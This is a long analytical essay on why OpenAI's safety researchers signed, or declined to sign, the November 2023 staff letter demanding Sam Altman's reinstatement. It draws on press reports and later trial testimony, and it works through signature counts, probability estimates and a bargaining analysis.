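# Why OpenAI's safety researchers signed the November 2023 letter backing Sam Altman

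## What happened in November 2023 and what the letter said

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday 20 November, about 745 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The next day, the board agreed to bring him back.

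Many of the signers worked on AI safety, either looking for ways to keep advanced AI under human control or working out what harm it might do and how to prepare for it. They were threatening the board of a charity whose purpose was to put the safe development of AI ahead of the company's profits. So many of the employees with the most obvious reason to support the board opposed it. They may have thought the company's collapse would end its safety work, stopped trusting the board, had money at stake, acted from loyalty to Altman and their colleagues, or signed because nearly everyone around them was signing.

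### How a charity came to control the company

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. According to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, they at first expected the work to be fairly cheap. Backers had pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. By 2019 it was clear that large AI models needed far more computing power than donations could buy.

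OpenAI therefore created a for-profit company underneath the nonprofit and capped what anyone could earn from it (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could make up to 100 times their investment, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Employees received stakes on similar terms. The nonprofit's board kept control. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its mission came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake, and the paperwork opened with a large purple box stating this. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at once, and only directors without one could vote where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict. The campaign group Not For Private Gain has quoted the matching clause in the company's later operating agreement, which ranks the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit".

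OpenAI also said in 2019 that it would concentrate on new technology rather than commercial products, but in November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which had more than 100 million users within about two months. Microsoft invested billions of dollars without getting a seat on the board. By the autumn of 2023 the business was reportedly worth $80 billion, and a board of six people governed it.

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) identifies the three outside directors as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University and had joined the board in 2021 with a stated focus on safety and long-term risk.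 McCauley and Toner also had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good possible, many of whose members regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023 and nobody had replaced them, so four votes were enough for almost any decision.

Those directors were supposed to guard the principles in OpenAI's Charter, a short statement from 2018. In it OpenAI wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Its mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits everyone, and the Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. In a clause unusual for any company, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first.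 But OpenAI also committed to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the ground that safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter could therefore support a director who wanted to hold the company back, or even let it fail, as well as an employee who wanted to keep it strong.

The board had complete power to remove the chief executive. It had much less power to find out what the chief executive was doing. McCauley made the point in testimony for the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which The Mendocino Voice (2026) covered: the nonprofit's structure was meant to withstand pressure from investors, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. (The arrangement has changed since. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit still controls the business, but since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation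 with ordinary shares and no ceiling on returns.)

### From the firing to the return

Around noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call and learned that he had been fired. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had voted to remove him. The board gave a single reason in its public notice (OpenAI, 2023), which was that a review had found Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", making it harder for the board to do its job. It gave no example and did not claim that Altman had endangered anyone or neglected safety. OPB's *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023) pointed out that the board had still not added to this explanation a week later. Its fuller reasons came out only after that.

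Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman but wanted to keep him as president, and he quit the same day. Three senior researchers then resigned: Szymon Sidor, Aleksander Madry, and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. SiliconANGLE (2023) described Madry as the head of a team evaluating potential risks from AI, so one of OpenAI's safety leaders had resigned in sympathy with Altman before anyone had drafted a letter. Microsoft had learned of the firing about a minute before the public did.

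On Saturday 18 November, under pressure from investors and staff, the directors began discussing Altman's return. Press accounts at the time reported that they agreed in principle to resign, then let the deadline pass. They were also considering a merger with Anthropic, a safety-focused rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Sutskever later testified that there were talks about this after the firing. Anthropic at first showed "excitement", according to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, but no merger followed. It would have been close to what the Charter's clause about a safety-minded competitor was meant for, though it's hard to imagine most of the staff seeing it that way.

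Altman came to the office on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, and posted a photograph of himself wearing a visitor's badge. The talks failed, and that night the board told staff he would not return. It replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

At 12:17 on Monday morning, Pacific time, The Information (2023) reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was hiring Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI staff. At 5:15 Sutskever wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. At 6:49 The Information reported the staff letter, with Sutskever among the signers. Employees who signed in that first wave therefore decided overnight, a few hours after learning that they could go to Microsoft.

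The remaining three directors held out through Monday. Late on Tuesday 21 November (already Wednesday on the East Coast, which is why many accounts give the 22nd), OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair the board, alongside Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, who stayed on.

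The formal handover came on 29 November. Altman and Taylor confirmed to staff that day that Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were leaving the board, that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer, and that there would be an independent review of the events. Madry, Pachocki and Sidor had already come back. "We didn't lose a single employee," Altman wrote. We don't know how many signatories would have left, because they never had to act on their threat.

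### The letter, claim by claim

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* carried the full text of the letter, which is only six paragraphs long. The letter opens with the company's achievements, including one sentence on safety: "Our work on AI safety and governance shapes global norms." The next sentence is about the millions of people who use OpenAI's products, and the accusations follow.

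The first part is about how the board acted. The signers wrote that "the process" of firing Altman and removing Brockman had jeopardized OpenAI's work and undermined its mission and the company, and that the board had shown it lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. They did not write that Altman had been candid, or that the decision would have been wrong if the directors had handled it better, so someone with serious doubts about Altman could have agreed with all of this part.

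The signers also wrote that OpenAI's leaders had asked many times for specific facts, but that the board had "never provided any written evidence". Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman before the firing, and that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Both Sutskever and Murati signed the letter. The complaint may still have been accurate, since the board kept the memo to itself and an ordinary employee would not have known about it.

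The signers also accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith and of being unable to carry out their duties. The letter presents these as things the leadership team realized after "they" listened to the board's concerns and tried to cooperate, so hundreds of people were vouching for meetings that most of them can't have attended. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* took the text as a sign that the leadership team was behind the plan to reinstate Altman, and the order of the names fits that reading. Murati's came first, followed by those of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. According to the board's notice, Murati had been running the company's safety functions as well as research and product.

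Besides the firing itself, the signers criticized only one specific decision by the board, replacing Murati with Shear. They called it contrary to the company's best interests.

The letter's last and most enduring accusation was that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed the substance under oath. He testified that executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever remembered her putting it even more bluntly than the letter does. The signers treated the remark as damning in itself and did not argue against it. But it has some support in the Charter, where OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same outcome, and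 promises to stop competing in some circumstances. Looking back, Sutskever said he could imagine extreme cases in which Toner would be right, but that November 2023 was "definitely" not one of them. This was probably the hardest sentence in the letter for a safety researcher to ignore, because it concerned the company's purpose.

The letter contains nothing about whether OpenAI was building AI too quickly, so a signature is not evidence of what a researcher thought about the pace of development. Fan and Nguyen cite the letter for their claim that the signers rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast without weighing safety, but no passage in it supports this.

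The signers demanded that all the current directors resign, including Sutskever, who had signed the letter himself. Before resigning, the board had to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Hurd, a former Republican congressman, had sat on OpenAI's board until earlier that year. The signers did not ask the nonprofit to give up control. They got most of what they wanted. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs, though not to their seats on the board, and Taylor became chair. Hurd did not join, and D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, kept his seat.

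The threat to resign is oddly worded. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft group under Altman and Brockman, and that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone at OpenAI. Two sentences later they wrote more firmly that "We will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. They gave no date, and they had only said they might take that step. The letter was not legally binding, and a signature did not show whether an employee intended to leave, intended to stay whatever happened, or had not decided. If the board gave in, employees would lose nothing by having signed.

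### Who worked on safety at OpenAI in 2023

When OpenAI set up the for-profit company in 2019, it had about 100 staff divided among capabilities, safety and policy. By 2023 it was nearly eight times that size, and its safety work was spread across several parts of the company.

The best known was the Superalignment team, which Sutskever and Jan Leike had led since July 2023. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, and the team worked on aligning future systems much smarter than any person. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, Leike said the team aimed to solve that problem by the middle of 2027. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to then. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that most members of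 Leike's earlier alignment team joined the new one. The earlier team had trained models on human feedback, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. For answers people couldn't judge alone, it wanted to train AI systems to help them, and eventually to train systems that could do alignment research themselves.

Madry's group was the Preparedness team. Its business was risk evaluation: finding out what dangerous things OpenAI's models might be able to do.

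A third group worked on policy and on the arrival of AGI more broadly, and by 2024 it included the AGI Readiness team. Rosie Campbell, who was at OpenAI during the crisis and on that team the following year, testified at the 2026 trial that its task was to think about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Its members worried especially about concentration of power, with a handful of companies controlling most of the world's AI capability. Their research was as much about institutions as about software, and Campbell told the court that the mission would be difficult to achieve without it.

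"Safety researcher" is a looser label than any of these team names. It covers everyone at OpenAI who worked mainly on alignment, risk evaluation, preparation for advanced AI, or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer). Some had spent years on the dangers of advanced AI before joining OpenAI, while others were machine-learning engineers who came to the subject through the job. There is no reason to assume they all saw the board the same way.

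## Which safety researchers signed and which did not

About 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter, but the safety researchers may have signed at a different rate. The Superalignment team had only about 20 members in late 2023, so the letter could have reached the 747 signatures it reportedly collected without any of them. At least one member, Sutskever, did sign. A more precise count would require a full list of names, and the fullest public list is about 45 short of the final total.

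### How the count rose

The letter began with around 500 signatures, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The technology journalist Kara Swisher put the number at 505 on Monday morning. It was roughly 650 later that morning, when The Daily Beast reported Sutskever's apology in *OpenAI Co-Founder Is Very Sorry About Sam Altman’s Shock Firing*. The New York Times then obtained a copy with 702 names. By 5:10 pm Eastern time, a little over seven hours after The Information reported the letter, the count was 738, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*.

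The Financial Times reported 747 signatures by the end of Monday, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter. The Irish Times also ran the report, as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Other accounts give 745. At Davos two months later, Altman recalled that "like 97%/98%" of the company had signed (Fortune, 2024), and 747 of 770 employees is 97%.

Sources give different signature counts mostly because reporters checked at different times. Published copies of the letter also lagged behind the real total. Silicon Republic noted that the copy in circulation had 599 signatures when about 700 people had already signed. On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still gave the total as "at least 725", fewer than the count from the previous afternoon.

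Reports also differ on the size of the company. Early ones used a round figure of 700 employees and later ones used 770, so the early percentages of staff who signed look too high.

| Signatures | Staff total in the report | Share as reported | Share of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 505 | 700 | 72% | 66% |
| about 650 | 700 | 93% | 84% |
| 702 | 770 | 91% | 91% |
| 738 | 770 | 96% | 96% |
| 747 | 770 | 97% | 97% |

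The Associated Press had a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an OpenAI employee, according to its story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). No evidence of false names has emerged since, and Altman did not dispute the total.

Almost everything known about which individual researchers signed comes from the 702-name copy of the letter, which was missing 68 employees. The final count was 745 or 747, leaving only 23 to 25 who had not signed. About two-thirds of the 68 therefore signed later, so a missing name on its own is poor evidence that somebody refused.

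### The interpretability authors

There seems to have been only one attempt to count how many members of a safety group signed. That week, people outside OpenAI compared the letter with the author list of the company's automated interpretability paper. In that work, published earlier in 2023, researchers had GPT-4 explain what individual neurons in a smaller language model respond to.

The paper had ten authors. One, Nick Cammarata, had left OpenAI about eight weeks before the crisis, so nine could have signed. The 702-name copy of the letter includes five of them: Steven Bills, Dan Mossing, Henk Tillman, Gabriel Goh and Sutskever. It does not include Leike, Leo Gao, Jeff Wu or William Saunders.

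That is 56% of the group, against 91% of the company. To see how surprising the gap is, suppose that each of the nine decided independently and had the same chance of signing as the average employee, 702/770 or about 0.912. The expected number of signatures would be 9 × 0.912, or about 8.2. The chance of getting five or fewer is the sum of the binomial probabilities from zero to five:

P(X ≤ 5) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.912^k × 0.088^(9 − k), for k = 0 to 5, ≈ 0.005

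Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k signers from nine people. The probability is about 0.5%. If the assumptions held, it would be hard to attribute this to chance.

The probabilities for this comparison don't hold up very well. The comparison began when someone checked the early list of 505 names against the OpenAI paper they knew best and was puzzled to find only two of its authors, Goh and Sutskever. If the paper's authors had signed at the normal rate, we would probably never have heard about it. A group that attracts attention because it looks odd will tend to give a small probability when someone calculates it afterwards.

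One way to correct for this is to look only at the 265 employees who were not on the 505-name list. Of these, 197, or about 74%, had signed by the time the list reached 702 names. At that rate, about five of the seven remaining authors would have signed, but only three did. The chance of three or fewer signing is about 8%, which is suggestive at best.

Leike, Gao, Wu and Saunders were also colleagues, and Leike was in charge of alignment work. If they talked it over and decided together to wait, their missing names reflect something closer to one decision than four, but the calculation treats them as four separate decisions. People were also still signing, so some of the four may have added their names that afternoon.

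The count suggests that these researchers were slower to sign than the rest of the company, and perhaps less willing, though more than half had signed by Monday afternoon. We can't draw conclusions from it about Madry's Preparedness team or the policy staff, because the paper came out of alignment and interpretability work.

### What individual researchers did

Two people who worked on safety and signed the letter have explained why under oath. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. Rosie Campbell testified at the same trial that she had feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft.

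On the Monday, Leike wrote on X that he thought the board should resign, which was the letter's main demand, but his name wasn't on the 702-name copy. He probably never signed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on his team, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he thought Leike and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy were the two most senior people who didn't sign. Leike does not seem to have explained publicly why he backed the demand but wasn't on the letter.

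Aschenbrenner is the only non-signer from the safety teams known to have given his reasons. He told Patel that he hadn't signed "despite pressure to do so". By Monday morning, when the letter was going round, he thought the board should probably resign because the directors had lost too much credibility and trust with the employees. But he objected that the letter "didn't call for an independent board", which he considered a basic of corporate governance.

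Taken literally, the complaint is not quite fair, because the signers did ask for two new lead independent directors. Zvi Mowshowitz puts it more carefully in *OpenAI #8*, a blog post on Aschenbrenner's account, where he says that the signers wanted the board to resign but did not ask for the new board as a whole to be independent. They put no limit on who could fill the remaining seats, and they demanded the reinstatement of Brockman, whose removal from the board was one of their grievances. A board with two outsiders and several executives would have met their demands, but it would have been much less able to overrule the chief executive than the board it replaced. That should bother anyone who thought that oversight of Altman was part of keeping AI safe.

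In the event, nobody on the first replacement board worked at OpenAI. Altman had a seat again by the time Aschenbrenner gave the interview.

Patel suggested to Aschenbrenner that he was one of about eight people who held out, and Aschenbrenner replied only that there were "not that many". Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* likewise called him one of very few who did not sign. The reported totals allow for 23 to 25 non-signers, but some of them may have been on leave, out of reach, or slow to respond.

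Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* checked the 702-name copy in 2024 and found that Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe were missing, as well as Leike, Aschenbrenner and Karpathy. Saunders was on the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo worked on governance and on forecasting how AI would develop. O'Keefe worked in policy and law, so whether he counts as a safety researcher is debatable. Gizmodo warned that any of them might have signed a later version. It looked only at people who had since left OpenAI, so it would have missed a safety researcher who declined to sign and stayed.

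Saunders and Gao do not appear to have said first-hand whether they signed the letter. Gao "liked" Leike's post calling for the board to resign, but this is weak evidence, since people like posts for many reasons. It is also unclear where Wu stood, or Miles Brundage (policy), Steven Adler (dangerous capability evaluations) and Richard Ngo (governance). What any of them did or wrote in later years is not good evidence of whether they supported the board at the time.

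### Wanting the board gone, wanting Altman back, and signing

Noam Brown, an OpenAI research scientist who signed, wrote on X that Monday that everyone at the company was "united". That was nearly true of the letter as a whole, but employees had to accept or decline all of it, including the calls for the board to resign and Altman to return, the accusations, and the threat to leave.

Leike and Aschenbrenner both thought the board should go, but neither called for Altman's return when he said so, and neither was on the 702-name copy of the letter. Someone could believe that the four directors were no longer able to govern the company and also that Altman should stay fired, but by Monday nobody was offering the staff both.

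Researchers could also sign without having a good opinion of Altman. Sutskever signed even though, as he confirmed at the trial, his memo to the board had described a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman and accused him of pitting executives against one another. Campbell also wanted Altman back, but as a way to keep the company from breaking up.

Other safety staff wanted Altman back for his own sake, or at least wrote as if they did. Voss, whom OpenAI had hired for alignment work, posted on X that she felt safe expressing herself to the leadership and chose "to continue building with these excellent leaders" (Voss, 2023). Madry's resignation suggests that he also wanted Altman back for his own sake.

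A signature therefore shows that a researcher preferred the letter's terms as a whole to whatever they expected to happen without it, or to the consequences of being seen not to sign. Signing was compatible with admiration, distrust or simply fear of collapse. A missing signature is even harder to interpret. The two non-signers whose views from that week are known both wanted the directors to resign, so treating missing names as support for the board would misclassify at least those two.

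Kokotajlo comes closest to being an exception. He told Fortune (2024) that he had begun to worry about OpenAI's changing culture before the crisis, and that the removal of board members focused on AGI safety had more or less settled the matter for him. His comments suggest he was sorry to see the board lose, but he made them nine months later, after resigning from OpenAI, and they were about the board members' removal, not the letter. We still don't know what he thought on 20 November 2023, when his colleagues were signing.

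## The case that signing protected OpenAI's safety work

Rosie Campbell told a jury in May 2026 that she had signed the letter only because she feared that without Altman, OpenAI's staff would end up at Microsoft, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. She believed Microsoft would be even less devoted to AI safety. At the time, she thought Altman's return was "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

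Sutskever gave the same jury a similar reason four days later. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that he had been concerned the instability after the firing would destroy OpenAI, and that he called switching sides "a Hail Mary". WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes him as saying, "I felt like I put my life into it". He still defended the decision to fire Altman, arguing that a company whose executives lack correct information can't reach any grand goal.

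Sutskever's view of the staff seems to have changed over that weekend. In October 2025 testimony, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". By Monday he could see that he had badly misjudged them.

But Sutskever, unlike Campbell, talked about saving the company rather than its safety work. The two aims overlap, since he told the jury that the Superalignment team had been doing "the most important work for the long term". But a merger with Anthropic might have kept the safety work going under people who cared about it, and Sutskever was "very unhappy" when the directors discussed one. When a lawyer asked him why, he answered only that he "just didn't want to". His attachment was at least partly to OpenAI itself, so Campbell is the better witness for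 the safety argument.

Campbell and Sutskever both spoke two and a half years after they signed, and both had reason to care how their signatures looked. Musk's lawyers called Campbell to help show that OpenAI had strayed from its mission under Altman. Her signature asking for Altman's return was awkward for that case, and her explanation made it less so. But she was under oath, and she didn't simply say what suited Musk, agreeing that his own AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Sutskever held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion when he testified, and he had to explain why he had helped both to remove Altman and to bring him back.

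Some evidence from the time suggests that people were already thinking this way. During the crisis, Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* predicted that OpenAI's best researchers would probably follow Altman to Microsoft, and that power over AI would shift to companies that might be "even less concerned about safety". In a post a few days later, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam (2023) called Altman's record on safety "far from perfect" but better by "a huge margin" than the next most likely outcomes. He disclosed a financial interest in the company and said he had firmly opposed commercializing AI in 2019. Neither source shows why any particular person signed, but both show that people were reasoning as Campbell did before the trial.

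### The argument step by step

Put together, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Altman and Brockman have gone, and senior researchers are resigning.
2. Microsoft will hire anyone from OpenAI who wants to follow them.
3. Most of the staff will go.
4. The ability to build OpenAI's models will go with them.
5. Safety researchers are useful only at a company that builds the leading models.
6. Microsoft will care less about their work than OpenAI does.
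7. The real choice is therefore between Altman at OpenAI and Altman at Microsoft, and OpenAI is better.

By Monday morning the departures and job offers were public, and it was reasonable to expect the technology to follow the people. Microsoft already had a license to use and sell OpenAI's technology, a right to its "know-how", and the supercomputers it had built for OpenAI. Nadella had said Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, explained that he meant the computing power underneath OpenAI's models, the products on top, and the programming interface around them. Nadella said he had been trying to reassure people who asked whether everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared. To a safety researcher, the same facts meant Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI if it had the staff.

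The claim that safety researchers have to work where the leading models are built is more debatable. The Superalignment team needed access to advanced models and a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI had promised it both. If the team had stayed after most of the staff left, it might have had neither, and nobody building the next model would have had to listen to it. But Anthropic was also building advanced models, and a researcher who cared only about the work could have tried to move there instead of staying at OpenAI or going to Microsoft. The board had considered making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Toner testified that she thought a merger with Anthropic was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". By Sutskever's account, the talks with Anthropic were extremely brief and took place before Monday, so hardly any of the staff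 could have counted on them when they signed.

Campbell described one incident that suggests Microsoft was likely to be worse for safety. Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal review body, had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think that model was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. TechCrunch also lists the incident among the red flags that led the board to fire Altman, so it does not count only against Microsoft.

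A more general reason to think Microsoft would have been worse is that Nadella, by his own testimony, was responsible to Microsoft's shareholders, whereas OpenAI's directors owed their duty to its mission. OpenAI's original agreements with Microsoft also gave Microsoft no rights to technology developed after OpenAI reached AGI. If the same researchers had built AGI as Microsoft employees, that limit would presumably not have applied, because Microsoft would have owned the work from the start.

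If the whole staff had moved to Microsoft, it would have had the same chief executive, the same researchers and perhaps the same safety teams, but mainly it would have lacked the nonprofit board. Yet to avoid that outcome, the signers demanded the resignation of the directors who had just used that board's power. They could reply that a new board would have the same legal powers and might use them more competently. But Piedmont Exedra reported that Campbell herself worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Nadella testified that the board candidates he suggested were mostly general business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety".

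The argument depends most heavily on the prediction that most of the staff would leave. If they stayed, there was a third possibility: OpenAI could lose Altman and some senior people but carry on under the board with its models, its computing contracts and most of its researchers. A safety researcher who distrusted Altman might well have preferred that outcome, but it was no longer available if nearly everyone was leaving.

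It was also unclear how much more cautious OpenAI would have been without Altman. Shear, the new interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he was not "crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for commercializing the models, Fortune (2023) reported. A researcher who wanted OpenAI to slow down therefore had little reason to expect that from the new leadership.

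### How Microsoft's offer changed the bargaining

Microsoft began preparing for a mass departure before the letter existed. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that internal documents shown in court revealed Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company by Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing. The American Bazaar reported that the legal work was finished within 24 hours. Nadella testified that he made the offer because employees were already planning to quit en masse, and he did not want them to start a separate company or be "picked off by these recruiters". He wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology", at OpenAI or at Microsoft.

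In bargaining theory, a side's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. On Friday, an OpenAI employee who wanted to quit in protest had a fairly poor one. They would have had to find another job, probably without most of their colleagues and perhaps without enough computing power to continue their research. Once Microsoft had offered everybody a job, they could leave together and continue much the same work, and safety researchers could leave without necessarily losing access to the leading models.

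Microsoft's offer made it easier for employees to leave en masse. Toner testified that it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to do so and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back. It also worsened the board's alternative to reinstating him. If the directors held out and the staff left, the board would control a charity with very little left to oversee.

Toner said the offer had "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. The directors therefore faced much the same problem as Campbell. They could believe that Altman was unfit to run OpenAI and still think the mission would be worse off if everybody followed him to Microsoft. McCauley also testified that the board reversed course after the staff began to side with Altman and after Microsoft worked to restore the previous arrangement.

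Nadella told the court that he did not want a mass move either, because it would have been "very bad for OpenAI and for Microsoft". Microsoft was a defendant in the case, so he had a reason to describe it as a rescuer, but his claim is plausible because the company had put $13 billion into OpenAI. If he was telling the truth, the outcome Campbell feared was Microsoft's fallback plan, and its job offer was useful to everyone who wanted Altman back even if nobody accepted it. Some later reports described the employees' threat as a bluff, but an employee deciding on Sunday night had no good way of knowing whether it was.

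### One signature and seven hundred

The signers were helping to create the danger that Campbell wanted to avoid. OpenAI was at risk of collapse largely because its employees were threatening, in the letter, to leave. Friday's resignations and Microsoft's hiring of Altman and Brockman by Sunday night added to the risk. But losing a few people, even very senior ones, would not necessarily have ended a company of 770, whereas losing hundreds might have.

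Some simple arithmetic shows why signing could make sense for each person and still be a mistake for all of them. Take a researcher who would most like OpenAI to carry on under the board without Altman, and would least like the staff to move to Microsoft. Give those outcomes values of 1 and 0. Altman's return to OpenAI is somewhere in between, at v. If the board holds out, there is a probability p that OpenAI survives, and otherwise the staff go to Microsoft. The value of the board holding out is then:

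p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The researcher should want the board to give in whenever v is greater than p. Suppose they think poorly of Altman and set v at only 0.3. If 700 colleagues have signed and p, OpenAI's chance of surviving without him, is 5%, they should still want him back, because 0.3 is greater than 0.05.

Now suppose that all the employees could decide together, before anyone has signed, and that they all have these same preferences. Without a letter, say, OpenAI has a 50% chance of surviving under the board. With one, there is a 90% chance that the board gives in, and only a 5% chance of survival if it doesn't. Not signing is worth 0.5. Signing is worth:

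0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.275

So the group does much worse by signing, even though each member is right to want the letter to succeed once the others have signed. This result depends on the numbers, which are only illustrative. If the employees valued Altman's return at 0.7, signing would be worth 0.635 and the group would be right to sign. It would also be right to sign if OpenAI had been almost certain to fall apart anyway, with people leaving a few at a time. In that case the letter may have helped keep the company together, because it turned many separate decisions to leave into an offer to stay on stated terms.

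In the safety researchers' defense, they could not decide for everyone. Most of OpenAI's staff did not work on safety and presumably did not share their preferences. A safety researcher who opened the letter on Monday morning, when about 650 colleagues had already signed, could not have stopped it. Even if all 20 or so members of the Superalignment team had signed and then withdrawn their names, about 727 of the final 747 signatures would have remained, or 94% of the company.

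I think this argument is a good answer to the charge that safety researchers caused the crisis, but a weaker explanation of why they signed.

If a single researcher could not have kept the staff from leaving by refusing to sign, that researcher could hardly have persuaded the board to give in by signing. Leike and Aschenbrenner were not on the 702-name copy, and OpenAI survived without them. A researcher who feared a collapse had good reason to hope that the letter succeeded, but to sign it they also needed to believe that a small chance of making a difference was worth taking, or to have some other reason, such as solidarity with colleagues or a wish not to stand out.

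The answer is also weaker for some people than for others. Employees who signed in the first wave, when the outcome was still open, did more to create the threat than those who joined after 650 others. Sutskever had much more influence than an ordinary signer, both over the crisis and over how it ended. The board had needed his vote to fire Altman, and when he publicly changed sides, he left three directors defending a decision he now regretted.

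The safety researchers might also have had disproportionate influence as a group. They could have published their own letter, asking for a new and fully independent board without demanding Altman's return. It probably wouldn't have stopped the others from leaving, but it would have made it harder for the people negotiating the new board to treat safety as a side issue. But someone would have had to organize it overnight, while about 500 of their colleagues were already signing the letter backing Altman.

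## The case that the board could no longer be trusted

A safety researcher could want the directors gone even if they didn't fear a mass move to Microsoft or think well of Altman. Leike and Aschenbrenner both thought the board should resign. By Monday the directors had told staff almost nothing about why they had fired Altman, and had spent much of the weekend discussing his return.

### What staff knew by Monday morning

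The directors' one-sentence explanation on Friday was that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Executives then told staff in a memo that the reason was not malfeasance. That ruled out the kind of offense that would have settled the matter at once, and employees still had to guess what Altman had not been candid about.

At an all-hands meeting after the firing, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", The Information reported from a transcript. He rejected both descriptions and defended the decision. Employees had already been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, and some took the question to imply that Sutskever thought Altman was commercializing the technology too fast. So a safety researcher could still believe that the board had acted for the sake of safety, and had reason to wait for details.

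The board gave few details. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley later testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." This is secondhand, but if the reports were right, employees were hearing a much more vivid account from Altman and Brockman than from the board.

The directors did issue a second statement on Sunday. In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Field quotes them as calling their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission". They also wrote that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. This charge was clearer than Friday's, but they still gave no example. The statement was also hard to reconcile with the talks about bringing him back. Altman texted Murati to ask why the board had been "saying all weekend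 they wanted me back". Even a researcher ready to believe Altman was unfit to run OpenAI might well have asked the same thing.

The directors had chosen Shear, the third person to run OpenAI since Friday morning. He had asked about their reasons for removing Altman before he took the job, and he told staff that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety. He also wrote that the board had handled the removal very badly, and he promised an investigation.

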